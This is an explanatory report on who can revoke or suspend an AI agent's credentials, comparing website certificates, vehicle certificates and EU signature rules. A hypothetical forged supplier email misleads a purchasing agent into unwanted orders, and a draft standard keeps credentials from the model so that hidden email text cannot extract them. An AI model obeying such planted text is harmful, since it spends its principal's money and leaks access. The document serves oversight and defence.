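# Who should hold the power to revoke an AI agent's credentials

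## What an agent's credentials are and the ways to cut them off

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a large language model and acts on its output, for example by reading email, searching databases, placing orders or starting other programs. Most of the services it uses require a credential, which is a key, token or certificate that proves who the agent is or what it may do. If a service stops accepting the credential, the agent loses access to that service whether or not it cooperates, so outsiders can use credentials to stop an agent.

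Companies gave credentials to software long before there were agents. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, report that enterprises have more than 80 machine identities for every human one, including ordinary automated accounts as well as agents. An ordinary account runs a fixed program, but an agent chooses its next step as it goes, so whoever gives it a credential cannot know in advance how it will use it. This makes the ability to revoke the credential more important. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes revocation as the way a principal, the person for whom an agent acts, ends an agency relationship at common law. With software agents, several companies stand between the principal and the agent, and each controls part of the means of revocation.

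### The parties

In a hypothetical case, a firm of 40 people runs a purchasing agent that reads suppliers' quotes in the firm's Google mailbox, orders parts on an online supplier marketplace, and pays with a payment token, which stands in for the firm's card and has a monthly limit. The agent has started three other agents, called sub-agents, and given each part of its authority. One collects quotes and another places orders. The third tracks and reroutes deliveries, and it runs on an outside freight company's servers.

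The firm is the principal, meaning that the agent acts on its behalf with authority the firm delegated, in practice when an employee clicked through a consent screen. The runtime provider hosts and runs the agent. It keeps the agent's loop, tools and memory, stores most of its tokens, and issues some credentials to prove that a given program is running on its machines. The model provider serves the language model, issues and checks one key, and normally sees no other credential. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, would bar the model from any access to the agent's credentials, so that text hidden in an email cannot trick it into disclosing them. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, so the wording may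 change.

Google's mail service and the marketplace are platforms, which are third-party services that the agent visits and that decide whether to accept its credentials. Platforms often issue credentials as well as check them, so "issuer" is a role, held by whoever created a credential and can declare it void. A competent authority is a public body with legal power to order someone to restrict or withdraw an AI system. It does not issue, store or check credentials, so it has to work through the parties that do.

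Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, sort the parties into five layers: human user, operator, main agent, sub-agent and the service being accessed. They have no layer for the model provider or for a public authority. Leaving these out is reasonable in a review of whose authority an agent exercises, but either can stop an agent.

### What each credential proves

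The simplest credential is the API key, a fixed string of characters that a program sends with each request. Any program that has the key can use it, and Surapani and colleagues point out that the service cannot tell the intended agent from a compromised program using the same key. SC Media, a trade publication, adds that access through such a key is all or nothing, so revoking it to stop one task also stops every other task that relies on it. Kasselman and colleagues call static keys an "antipattern" for agents, but most organisations use them anyway, according to SC Media.

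The agent's access to the mailbox instead uses OAuth, a standard that lets one service act for a user at another without learning the user's password. In Google's version, the runtime provider sends the employee's browser to a Google page, where the employee logs in and agrees to a list of permissions. Google returns a code, which the runtime provider exchanges for two tokens. The agent sends the first, a short-lived access token, with each request to the mailbox. The runtime provider stores the second, a longer-lived refresh token, and uses it to get a new access token whenever the old one expires, without asking the employee again.

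Both tokens depend on the user's permission. *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026), another draft standard, distinguishes this permission, called the authorization, from a refresh token, which neither grants nor renews it. The permission may have no end date. Under an earlier version of the draft (IETF, 2025), a server that states no expiry has set no fixed upper limit. An employee who connected the mailbox in March may have forgotten about it by autumn, and the agent can still read the mail.

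A well-made token identifies both the user who delegated authority and the agent that acts. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a digital identity standards body, reports that agents often impersonate the user instead. The purchasing agent does this when it logs in to the marketplace with the firm's user name and password. The marketplace cannot distinguish the agent from the staff, so it cannot block the agent without blocking them too.

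Other credentials identify the program rather than the user. A workload certificate shows which program is running and in what environment. The runtime provider's systems check the program's environment, issue a certificate bound to a cryptographic key, and replace it automatically after a short time. Surapani and colleagues note that the receiving service still needs to know which user and which task the program is acting for.

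Signed web requests do a similar job on the open web. Under IETF's working draft *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), the agent signs its requests with a private key, and the website checks the signature against public keys that the agent's operator publishes in a directory at a known address. South compares this to a passport. The signature shows who sent the agent but doesn't give it access to an account.

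An agent identifier is a name that proves nothing until a credential binds it to a key. Identifiers still matter because anyone who wants an agent stopped has to specify which one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists support for intervention when an agent malfunctions or causes harm as one purpose of identifiers and credentials. Many identifiers now in use serve that purpose poorly. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey, points out that Agent Cards, the published descriptions that agents use to identify themselves to one another, are self-declared, and that no third party vouches for the model behind the card or for its behaviour. The survey also cites a practitioners' group that wants an authoritative registry and an owner of record for every machine identity. Without such an owner, a platform that detects a misbehaving agent may have nobody to contact.

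### Six actions that go by the name of revocation

Strictly, revoking a credential means declaring it void before it expires. Only the issuer can do this, though OAuth gives the company holding a token a standard way to request it. How quickly revocation takes effect depends on how platforms check tokens. In one method described by Kasselman and colleagues, the platform checks a token with the issuer and learns of the revocation the next time it checks. In the other, the platform validates the token itself and keeps accepting it until it expires, unless someone tells the platform about the revocation. Even after every platform rejects a token, some effects of its earlier use may remain. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) list credentials the agent derived from the token earlier, permissions a service has cached, and work a service accepted while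 the token was valid.

Suspending a credential makes it unusable for a time, and it can later be reinstated. The issuer can suspend it, and a runtime provider can get much the same effect by withholding stored tokens from the agent. Surapani and colleagues recommend four states for an agent's identity (registered, active, suspended, retired), so that nobody has to delete an agent to stop it. Anything that survives a revocation also survives a suspension. Suspension also leaves the underlying grants in place, so a careless reinstatement restores all the suspended authority at once.

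A platform can refuse a credential on its own service without anyone's consent. The credential stays valid elsewhere, so an agent that a marketplace turns away can still read its firm's mail.

Disabling targets the agent and leaves its credentials unchanged. The runtime provider can end the process, or the model provider can stop answering its calls. Zhu and Wang caution that when a process exits, this shows only that one process has stopped. Queued jobs, timers and sub-agents on other machines can carry on, and anyone with a copy of a stored key can still use it. Cancelling a task is weaker still, because the common agent protocols treat a cancellation as a request. In their tests, an already scheduled action went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only retired the authority at its source. The action failed in two runs that also placed a block at the point where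 it would take effect. These few runs on a purpose-built test suite show that cancelling a task or retiring authority at its source can fail to stop a scheduled action, but not how often this matters in practice.

Some runtimes disable an agent and revoke its credentials in one step. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites NVIDIA's OpenShell. Whenever someone restarts an agent's sandbox, the closed environment it runs in, OpenShell issues new credentials, which invalidates the old ones. A runtime can do this for credentials it issued itself, but it would have to ask Google to revoke the mailbox token.

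An issuer can also let a credential expire by setting its lifetime in advance and then not renewing it, though the credential keeps working until that time runs out. Kasselman and colleagues propose short lifetimes as an alternative to explicit revocation. This suits workload certificates, because the runtime provider controls each renewal, but it works poorly for the mailbox, because a runtime provider that holds a refresh token can get a new access token when the old one expires. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe a stricter approach called just-in-time access, in which a system grants each right when a task needs it and withdraws it when the task is done.

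The most complete way to cut off an agent is to delete its identity. South stresses that this differs from revocation, because a compromised agent whose identity someone has "merely" revoked may keep its registration and trust relationships, which remain a dormant threat. South proposes sending a delete command through SCIM, the standard that organisations use to open and close staff accounts across many services, and then notifying every connected service to purge the agent from its access lists. An organisation's identity administrator would send the command, while on a consumer platform the user would delete the agent. The extension that lets SCIM treat an agent as an account holder was still experimental when South wrote, and a firm of 40 people may have no SCIM system at all.

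Surapani and colleagues would instead retire an identity and preserve its audit records, because an investigator may later have to prove which agent did what. South also wants durable logs, and a firm can delete the agent's entitlements while keeping its history, so the two positions conflict less than they appear to. Orders the marketplace accepted last week stand in either case.

### What the purchasing agent holds

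In the inventory below, an asterisk marks a lifetime assumed for the example. The firm opened its own account with the model provider and pasted the key into the runtime provider's settings.

| Credential | Issuer | Lifetime | Who can cut it off today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email access token | Google | One hour* | Employee who granted it, firm's Google administrator, Google |
| Email refresh token | Google | No fixed end; lapses after six months without use | The same three; the runtime provider can ask Google to void it |
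| Marketplace login | Marketplace | Until someone changes the password or closes the account* | Firm, marketplace |
| Payment token | Firm's payment provider | One year* | Firm, payment provider; the marketplace can refuse it |
| Model API key | Model provider | No expiry* | Firm, model provider |
| Workload certificate | Runtime provider | One hour, renewed automatically* | Runtime provider |
| Key for signing web requests | Runtime provider | Until replaced* | Runtime provider; any website can refuse it |
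| Tokens of the quote and ordering sub-agents | Runtime provider | Eight hours* | Runtime provider |
| Token of the delivery sub-agent | Marketplace | 30 days* | Marketplace |

Google's rules for the email grant are too complicated to fit in two rows. According to Nango, which publishes troubleshooting advice for developers, an employee who removes an application from the Google account voids all its tokens at once, and a password reset ends any refresh token that covers Gmail. Tokens can also be voided without anyone deciding to revoke them, because Google limits each account to 100 refresh tokens per application and the next one voids the oldest without warning. The runtime provider sees an error, but Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026) warns that the error alone often does not reveal the exact reason, which may be a restriction by Google, the user or an administrator.

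Suppose a forged supplier email misleads the agent, and it starts ordering parts the firm doesn't need. An employee notices and removes the agent from the Google account, but it only loses the mailbox and keeps ordering. The runtime provider can stop the main agent and the two sub-agents on its own machines, but not the delivery sub-agent, which runs at the freight company on a token from the marketplace. If the model provider voids the agent's key, the agent has no model to call, but its other credentials still work. The marketplace can block the agent's login and void the delivery token, but the mailbox stays open and the payment token can still be used elsewhere.

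The firm can cut off the most credentials, provided somebody there kept a list of the companies involved, by contacting Google, the marketplace, the payment provider and the model provider in turn. It cannot void what the runtime provider issued, and closing the marketplace account ends the delivery token only if the marketplace built its system that way. A competent authority would first have to identify all these companies. SC Media suggests testing whether an organisation can withdraw one user's access and immediately end everything that any agent is doing on that user's behalf. Neither this firm nor any of its suppliers can do that.

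Yet nearly all of them can end part of the agent's authority without asking the others. If the payment provider cancels its token an hour after the marketplace accepts a valid order, the firm owes money that its agent cannot pay. If Google revokes the agent's access to the mailbox before a supplier's notice of a price change arrives, the agent never reads the notice and orders at the old price. The runtime provider then has only an error message to help it work out who cut the agent off.

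## How revocation works for website certificates

The companies that issue and check website certificates have agreed on written rules for who may request a revocation, who must carry it out and how quickly. The purchasing agent's suppliers share no such rules. The web's rules have failed publicly several times, and the companies involved then had to explain who delayed, for how long and why.

### What a certificate certifies

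When a browser opens a secure connection, the website sends a certificate, which is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular domain name. The site then proves it holds the matching private key. This shows that the browser has reached the domain in the address bar, and usually nothing more. A fraudster who registers a lookalike domain can get a valid certificate for it.

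A certificate authority (CA), such as DigiCert or the non-profit Let's Encrypt, signs the certificate after checking that the applicant (called the subscriber once it has a certificate) controls the domain. For example, the applicant might have to publish a random value at the domain for the CA to find. Another CA has signed the CA's own certificate, and the chain continues up to a root certificate, which a browser accepts because its maker put it on a built-in list. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) point out in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* that any CA can issue a certificate for any domain. One careless CA therefore endangers sites that have never dealt with it.

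Someone who steals a site's private key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires, unless the certificate authority (CA) revokes it first. The certificate's holder can request revocation, but only the CA can carry it out. Anyone else can report a problem to the CA. If the CA is at fault, a browser maker can distrust it, so the browser stops accepting its certificates.

### Who may ask, who must act and how quickly

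Certificate authorities (CAs) and browser makers set their common rules by vote in the CA/Browser Forum. A change needs two-thirds of the CAs' votes and more than half of the browser makers', so neither side can rewrite the rules alone.

Section 4.9 of the CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly‐Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026) allows three parties to start a revocation: the subscriber, the certificate authority (CA), and a registration authority, which helps the CA vet applicants. Browser makers, visitors and other third parties can file a "Certificate Problem Report" that gives the CA reasonable cause to revoke. The CA must accept revocation requests and problem reports at any hour and publish instructions for reporting.

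Within 24 hours of a report, the CA must investigate and send preliminary findings to both the subscriber and the person who reported the problem. It then works out with them whether to revoke and on what date. It should consider how serious the problem is, how revocation would affect the site and its visitors, how many reports have come in, and who sent them. A police complaint about illegal activity on a site should count for more than a shopper's complaint about goods that never arrived. Section 4.9 gives the reporter no appeal if the CA decides against revoking.

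The CA's discretion ends once it has established one of 16 grounds. Five of them carry a deadline of 24 hours. For the other eleven the CA should act within 24 hours and must act within five days. These are the main ones:

| What the CA learns | Latest time to revoke |
|---|---|
| The subscriber wants the certificate revoked, or never authorised it | 24 hours |
| Someone else has the private key, or could easily compute it | 24 hours |
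| The check on who controls the domain was unreliable | 24 hours |
| Someone misused the certificate, or the subscriber broke its agreement with the CA | 5 days |
| A court has taken away the subscriber's right to the domain name | 5 days |
| Information in the certificate is wrong | 5 days |
| The CA broke the issuing rules in some other way | 5 days |

Only the subscriber can have a certificate revoked without giving a reason. Anyone else, including the certificate authority (CA), needs one of the listed grounds. In a public discussion in 2024, a DigiCert representative opposed letting CAs revoke at will because some CAs had tried to use revocation to keep customers from leaving.

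Until 2018, the 24-hour limit applied to all 15 grounds for revocation then on the list. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC6 version 3* (2018) extended the limit to five days for cases without an immediate threat.

The rules don't allow a CA to suspend a certificate. An entry on a revocation list must stay there until the certificate's expiry date, so a CA that revokes a certificate by mistake cannot reinstate it and has to issue a new one.

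All these duties fall on the CA. The section on checking contains no requirement for browsers, only a note that whoever relies on a certificate should check its status. Even if a CA meets every deadline, a revoked certificate will still work in any browser that doesn't check its status.

### Getting the revocation to the browser

The oldest method is the certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed file in which the CA lists the serial numbers of certificates it has revoked. The browser downloads the file and looks for the certificate it has just received. CAs have to publish an updated list within 24 hours of recording a revocation. The size of the files is a problem because a browser that checks properly has to fetch the list before it finishes connecting. Liu and colleagues downloaded 2,800 lists every day for six months and found that the median certificate depended on a 51-kilobyte list,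 while the largest list was 76 megabytes.

Engineers then designed the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which let a browser query the CA about a single certificate and receive a short signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". An exchange usually took less than a kilobyte, but it still delayed the page and showed the CA which site somebody at a given internet address was about to visit.

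In a variant called stapling, the website's server periodically fetches the signed answer and sends it with the certificate, so the visitor's browser doesn't need to contact the CA. Website operators had to switch stapling on, and few did. Liu and colleagues found that in March 2015 about 3% of certificates came only from servers that supported stapling, though they note that a single scan misses some of these servers.

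When a browser got no answer, because the CA's server was down or something on the network blocked the request, it usually accepted the certificate anyway, which engineers call soft-fail. Browser makers did not want users to blame the browser for a CA's outage. But soft-fail makes the check useless in the case that matters most, when an attacker is using a stolen key. The attacker normally has to get between the victim and the real site, for instance by running the wireless network in a café. From there the attacker can also block the request to the CA, so the browser accepts the certificate.

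Stapling alone doesn't close this gap, since the attacker can leave the answer out. The attacker can also staple an answer from before the revocation, because the Baseline Requirements allow an OCSP answer to remain valid for up to ten days. A subscriber could ask for a certificate marked "Must-Staple", which browsers were supposed to reject without a stapled answer, but Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP* reports that "a very small percentage" of its subscribers did so.

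Liu and colleagues wanted browsers to hard-fail, that is, to reject any certificate whose status they could not establish. Browser makers objected that this would make each CA's status server a single point of failure and an attractive target for attack. The researchers replied that CAs could distribute the answers through the networks that deliver other web content. That might have kept the servers running, but it wouldn't have helped a user on a hotel network that blocked status checks, where every secure site would have appeared broken.

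Their measurements show that revocation achieved little at the time. More than 8% of the certificates that had not yet expired in early 2015 had been revoked. Most of those revocations followed Heartbleed, a software flaw discovered in 2014 that let attackers read private keys from a server's memory. Before Heartbleed, the share was just over 1%. Earlier work that the researchers cite found that, a month after the flaw was announced, only about 13% of the site owners who should have revoked their certificates had done so.

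The researchers also ran 244 test configurations on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. No mobile browser checked for revocation. On desktops, every browser except Internet Explorer accepted certificates whose revocation status it could not determine. Chrome relied mainly on CRLSet, a list of selected revocations that Google sends to the browser in advance, which contained 0.35% of all revocations. Because site owners rarely revoked certificates and browsers rarely checked for revocation, site owners and browser makers could each say that their own effort was pointless.

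### What has changed since 2015

Firefox now has a much better method. Mozilla's *CRLite* describes how the company gathers all the revocations for certificates that appear in public issuance logs, compresses them and sends them to every desktop installation of Firefox. The browser then checks each certificate against this local data without contacting anyone, so an attacker on the network has no request to block and the CA learns nothing about the visit. The roughly 3,000 revocation lists that CAs publish total 300 megabytes, while CRLite conveys the same information in about 300 kilobytes a day and updates every 12 hours. Mozilla has since begun to bring it to Firefox on Android.

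Other browsers lag behind Firefox. When Mozilla announced CRLite in 2025, Chrome's list held about 35,000 of some four million revocations, or roughly 1%. Google selects them by hand, but Mozilla argues that nobody can reliably pick out the revocations that matter for security. About half of all revocations carry no reason code, and owners may not want to admit that someone stole a key. Even in Firefox, a thief may be able to use a stolen key for a day and a half after the subscriber reports the theft, because the CA has 24 hours to act and the next update can take up to 12 more. The time Mozilla needs to collect the lists adds to that delay.

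The forum no longer requires CAs to support OCSP, and Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason. Let's Encrypt did not intentionally keep records of who asked about which site, but it could have kept them by accident, or a government could have compelled it to collect them. The service was also expensive to run. At its peak in 2025, it handled about 340 billion requests a month.

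The other response to unreliable revocation is to let certificates expire sooner. Since January 2026, any Let's Encrypt subscriber has been able to choose a certificate that lasts 160 hours, a little over six days. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) presents these as a way to depend less on revocation. The forum is also cutting the maximum lifetime of ordinary certificates in stages. It fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029.

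A CA may choose not to support revocation for short-lived certificates, and none of the deadlines above apply to them. If a thief takes the key on the first day, the owner may have to wait five more days for the certificate to expire. With a 47-day certificate the wait would be far too long, so most sites still need revocation. *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* (2016) notes that short lifetimes also don't help when a CA goes wrong, because CA certificates, especially root certificates, have to last much longer.

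### DigiCert, July 2024

The largest public test of the 24-hour rule began with an underscore missing from some of DigiCert's domain checks. In one of its methods for checking a domain, the customer published a random value as part of a new address under that domain. The rules required an underscore in front of the value so that it could never coincide with a real address. From 2019, one path through DigiCert's software neither added the underscore nor checked for it. DigiCert (2024) called the odds of a collision "practically negligible", and the error affected about 0.4% of the relevant validations. The rules still required revocation within 24 hours because the error was a fault in domain validation.

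Anyone may report a problem, and an outsider had emailed DigiCert about its random values several weeks earlier. DigiCert investigated and found nothing, partly because the person had not named a particular certificate. After the person asked again, DigiCert consulted other members of the forum and found the fault in a further review.

According to Rowley (2024) in *DigiCert*, an incident report on Mozilla's public tracker, DigiCert filed its first notice of the fault at 02:17 UTC on 29 July. It took until 22:36 that evening to identify the affected certificates and write to customers, and it counted its 24 hours from then. A representative defended this by saying the guidelines were ambiguous about when the 24 hours begin. Counted from the first notice, most of the 24 hours had passed before any customer heard about the problem.

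The next morning DigiCert learned that Alegeus Technologies, whose customers use its sites to reach their healthcare accounts, had asked a US federal court for a temporary restraining order. The court granted it that evening, almost four hours before the deadline, and barred DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates. Less than an hour after receiving the order, DigiCert extended the deadline to 3 August for all affected customers. It revoked 83,267 certificates in five days instead of one.

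The order covered only one customer, so it doesn't explain the rest of the delay. Before deciding, DigiCert had been talking to browser makers and to customers who ran critical infrastructure. About three hours after the decision, a US government alert, CISA's *DigiCert Certificate Revocations* (2024), warned that the revocations might temporarily take down websites and services. Once one customer had an exception, many others applied for one, and DigiCert had no procedure for judging their claims. Reviewing them overwhelmed its staff, so it gave the extra days to every customer who had not yet replaced their certificates.

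Most customers could not replace a certificate in a day. DigiCert mainly blamed a lack of automation, since most of the organisations still installed certificates by hand. Some mistook the warning email for phishing, and others did not log in to their accounts during the five days.

Chrome's representatives told DigiCert that they expected it to follow the rules and that they had no authority to grant exceptions, because no single organisation owns the requirements. They also said that this delay alone would not lead them to act against DigiCert. Nobody could therefore extend the deadline, and missing it once carried no definite penalty. DigiCert had to weigh the disruption that revoking on time would cause its customers against the risk that a delay would damage its standing with browser makers.

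The lawsuit worried other people in the industry more than the delay did. *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a set of slides for a CA/Browser Forum meeting, quotes a description of such orders as a way for subscribers to do "an end-run around important technical security controls". Alegeus had argued that revocation would harm it and millions of its customers, that waiting would not harm DigiCert, and that DigiCert had caused the problem. It also called the deadline "self-imposed", although the 24-hour limit comes from the Baseline Requirements. The slides respond that subscribers have to acknowledge the CA's right to revoke immediately when those requirements call for it. They add that someone needs to explain to a court how revocation benefits the public. The second point is the stronger reply, because revocation protects a site's visitors, and no one spoke for them in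 the case.

If DigiCert was right about the odds, the extra days probably harmed nobody, and Alegeus had a reasonable case. But a customer could seek the same kind of court order when a thief has the key. One participant in the tracker discussion concluded that CAs should revoke first and notify customers afterwards. That would leave no time for a lawsuit, but it would also have taken healthcare sites offline without warning. Others wanted DigiCert to ban customers who go to court. DigiCert answered that it did not think it could restrict people's right to use the legal system.

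The forum has since tightened its rules on preparing for such events. CAs must have a mass revocation plan with current customer contacts, assigned roles and target times. Since December 2025, they have also had to declare publicly that they test the plan every year. The tests don't involve revoking certificates in use, so they cannot show whether customers would manage to replace theirs.

### When the issuer is the problem

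A certificate authority (CA) can revoke only the certificates it knows about, and it may have reasons not to revoke even those. Browser makers can then distrust the CA itself.

Browser makers removed DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority (CA), from their built-in lists of trusted CAs in 2011, after an intruder used its systems to issue fraudulent certificates for other organisations' domains. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* cites the case, together with Heartbleed, as evidence that browsers need working revocation. Revoking fraudulent certificates one by one requires a complete list of them, which a compromised CA may not have. Removing DigiNotar made browsers reject even the fraudulent certificates that nobody had found, but it also made them reject the certificates of DigiNotar's legitimate customers.

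Revoking a larger CA disrupts more websites. *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* describes this as the problem of CAs that are too big to be revoked. In 2024, browser makers found a way to reduce the damage when they withdrew trust from Entrust, a long-established CA. In Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), the Chrome security team cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. According to *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024), many of those failures were late revocations.

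Chrome stopped accepting Entrust certificates issued after 11 November 2024 but let older ones run until they expired, which gave site owners months to find another CA. Apple's and Mozilla's cut-off dates fell later the same month, according to the *Entrust Distrust Banner* page from DigiCert, a competitor of Entrust. Companies that still wanted to trust Entrust on their own computers could override Chrome's decision. Wilkinson (2024), responding for Entrust in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, said the company was disappointed, understood what had led to the decision and was committed to improving.

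A dated cut-off suits a careless CA. It would have been no use against DigiNotar, where the dangerous certificates already existed.

### What carries over to agents

The web's rules let many people ask for a revocation and require one party to carry it out. A similar arrangement would help in the case of the purchasing agent, where the supplier marketplace may be the first to notice strange orders but cannot void the tokens that the runtime provider issued. If the marketplace had a right to report the problem, and the runtime provider had a duty to investigate and answer within a fixed time, the marketplace could start the revocation process without directly controlling another company's credentials. The firm, as principal, would be in the subscriber's position and could request revocation without giving a reason.

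A deadline needs a defined starting point, or the company that has to meet it will choose one. It also needs someone with the authority to grant extensions and criteria for granting them. DigiCert had to invent both under pressure, and customers with urgent reasons for an extension got the same five days as those who had missed an email.

Issuers will tend to delay revocation when it hurts the people who pay them. Subscribers pay most CAs, while the visitors whom revocation protects pay nothing. A runtime provider has much the same incentive, since the firm pays it and the supplier who receives a false order does not. Browser makers can put pressure on CAs because a certificate that the main browsers reject is nearly worthless. No small group of companies has similar power over the issuers of agents' credentials, although a large platform can refuse agents on its own service.

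The comparison with AI agents fails because a certificate confirms identity, whereas an agent's token also gives it permission to act. When a CA revokes a certificate because of a faulty check, the site is usually still what it claimed to be, and the best outcome is a new certificate within minutes. That is why DigiCert and the browser makers put so much hope in automatic replacement. If an agent has started ordering unwanted parts, automatic replacement would defeat the purpose of revocation, because the new token would restore the permission that someone had just withdrawn. Short-lived agent tokens have the same weakness if the runtime provider can renew them without asking anyone.

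The agent's workload certificate and its key for signing web requests resemble website certificates more than the mailbox token does, since they mainly prove identity. In one respect, the mailbox token is easier to revoke than a website certificate, because Google both issues and checks it, while a CA has to tell billions of browsers it doesn't control that a certificate has been revoked.

The deadlines would need the most revision. A CA has 24 hours to deal with a stolen key, and in that time an agent that places an order every ten minutes can place 144. The web's rules allow up to five days for misuse, which makes some sense for certificates, because a site that misuses its certificate may still be the site named in it. Misuse will often be the reason for revoking an agent's token, though. The firm would want the token suspended within minutes while somebody investigates, but the web's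 rules don't permit suspension.

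## How revocation works for vehicles, electronic signatures and payment cards

A certificate authority can revoke a website's certificate on its own but cannot suspend it. In a US design for connected cars, by contrast, the organisation that decides on a revocation needs four others to carry it out. EU law lets countries allow certificates for electronic signatures to be suspended. Payment law makes a card's issuer pay for most fraud committed after the cardholder reports the card missing.

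### Connected vehicles

Cars with vehicle-to-vehicle radios broadcast their position, speed and path up to ten times a second so that nearby cars can warn their drivers of a likely collision. Each car signs its messages with a certificate, without a person approving each message. This makes the cars' certificates the closest parallel to an agent's credentials. A faulty or hacked radio can send false positions, so other cars need a way to know when to ignore it.

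*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that an industry consortium developed under an agreement with the US Department of Transportation. At full scale, it would issue about 300 billion certificates a year to 300 million vehicles. The paper covers the design and includes little about how revocation has worked on the road.

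Anyone with a few roadside receivers could track a car that always used the same certificate. Each car therefore gets at least 20 certificates for each week, none of which identifies the car, and switches between them, for example every five minutes. A three-year supply is more than 3,000 certificates, so listing all of them for every revoked car would make the revocation list far too long.

The designers also did not want any single organisation to know which certificates belong to the same car. The registration authority knows which car requested certificates but cannot read them. The pseudonym certificate authority creates the certificates without knowing who will receive them. Two linkage authorities each supply part of a hidden number, the linkage value, that goes into every certificate. Separate organisations have to run these four bodies.

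The linkage value is what makes a short revocation list possible. For each car, each linkage authority picks a random seed and derives a new one from it every week:

s(i) = H(id ‖ s(i − 1))

Here s(i) is the seed for week i, id is the linkage authority's own identifier, and H is a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. From the week's seed the authority then derives a number p(i, j) for the car's certificate j. The pseudonym certificate authority combines the numbers from the two linkage authorities with the exclusive-or operation, which compares them bit by bit, and puts the result in the certificate:

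L(i, j) = p₁(i, j) ⊕ p₂(i, j)

Somebody with both seeds for a given week can compute all the car's linkage values from that week onwards. One seed alone is useless. A revocation then works like this:

1. A car receives suspicious messages, for instance from a vehicle that claims to be three metres to the left of its true position and so sets off warnings in oncoming traffic. It sends the messages and their certificates in a signed, encrypted report. A proxy hides the reporting car's network address, and the registration authority shuffles reports from many cars, so that nobody can reconstruct the reporter's route.
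2. A fifth organisation, the misbehaviour authority, analyses the reports. To find out whether two certificates belong to the same car, it gets their encrypted linkage data from the pseudonym certificate authority and asks one linkage authority whether they match. The linkage authority can answer with a plain yes or no.
3. If the misbehaviour authority decides to revoke, the pseudonym certificate authority gives it a code for the original certificate request. The registration authority uses the code to find the car and put it on an internal blacklist, without telling the misbehaviour authority which car it is. The car will get no more certificates.
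4. The registration authority tells the misbehaviour authority where to find the car's seeds, and both linkage authorities hand over the seeds for the current week.
5. The misbehaviour authority publishes the two seeds on a signed revocation list. Other cars use them to compute the revoked car's linkage values and ignore any message whose certificate contains one.

Brecht and colleagues recommend that the pseudonym certificate authority and the linkage authorities demand signed proof of each request, limit the number of requests and keep logs for regular audits. These measures protect drivers against tracking by insiders, but less well against wrongful revocation, because the other organisations see only codes and encrypted numbers and cannot judge whether a car misbehaved. At most, they might notice an unusual number of requests from the misbehaviour authority.

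Publishing the seeds doesn't expose the car's earlier journeys, because nobody can run the hash function backwards. But if the revoked car keeps broadcasting, anyone with the list can track it from then on.

The design sets no deadline for revocation. The misbehaviour authority might publish a list daily, or continually as new cases come in, and cars that have the list can pass it to others on the road. In one simulation, a single roadside transmitter covered the Zurich area within a few hours. Storage is a tighter limit, because manufacturers need only provide space for 10,000 entries, or one for every 30,000 vehicles in the full fleet. A car may therefore have to keep only the most serious or the nearest cases.

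Brecht and colleagues note that no revocation list would be necessary if cars had to fetch new certificates often, because the registration authority could refuse to issue new ones. Cars don't have reliable enough connections for that. An agent normally has to be online to do anything for its principal, so its issuer can rely much more on refusing to renew its credentials.

There is currently no way to undo a revocation, so somebody has to wipe the device and enrol it again in a secure environment. The design also has no rule about who pays for losses. Both gaps matter less for cars than they would for agents, because the messages only produce warnings and don't steer or brake, so a wrongly revoked car can still be driven. A firm whose purchasing agent is wrongly revoked may be left without parts.

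Certificates in this system also identify the body that may revoke them. An attacker who takes over one body that signs revocation lists can falsely revoke only the devices under that body's jurisdiction. The root certificate authority can revoke the misbehaviour authority, and a group of "electors" can vote to remove a root certificate authority. If an agent's credentials named an authorised revoker in the same way, the supplier marketplace would know where to report strange orders.

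### Electronic signatures and identity wallets in the EU

The EU's eIDAS Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014, consolidated text on EUR-Lex), covers electronic signatures and, since a 2024 amendment, digital identity wallets. A "qualified" electronic signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. It requires a certificate from a qualified trust service provider, a company that a national supervisory body has approved.

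When a provider decides to revoke a certificate, Article 24(3) requires it to publish the revocation within 24 hours of receiving the request. The provider therefore cannot choose when the 24-hour period starts, whereas DigiCert did. The article doesn't specify who may request revocation or on what grounds.

A revocation takes effect when the provider publishes it. Suppose a company director reports at nine in the morning that someone has stolen her signing key, and the provider publishes the revocation at eight the next morning. A contract the thief signs during those 23 hours still carries a valid certificate. Article 32 also requires that the key was of a kind the director could keep under her sole control, but software that checks the signature cannot tell who used the key. She would have to dispute the contract afterwards.

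Article 13 makes a provider liable for damage it causes by intentionally or negligently breaking the rules, and a qualified provider must prove it did not act intentionally or negligently. If the provider publishes the revocation late, it will probably have to pay. If it acts promptly and within the 24 hours, the regulation gives the director no claim against it, and national law decides whether she or the other party to the contract bears the loss.

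Under Article 28(4), nobody can restore a revoked signature certificate, so its owner needs a new one. But Article 28(5) lets member states allow temporary suspension. The certificate is invalid while suspended, and anyone who checks its status must be able to see that it is suspended. In a country that allows suspension, a director who may only have mislaid her signing card can suspend the certificate while she looks for the card.

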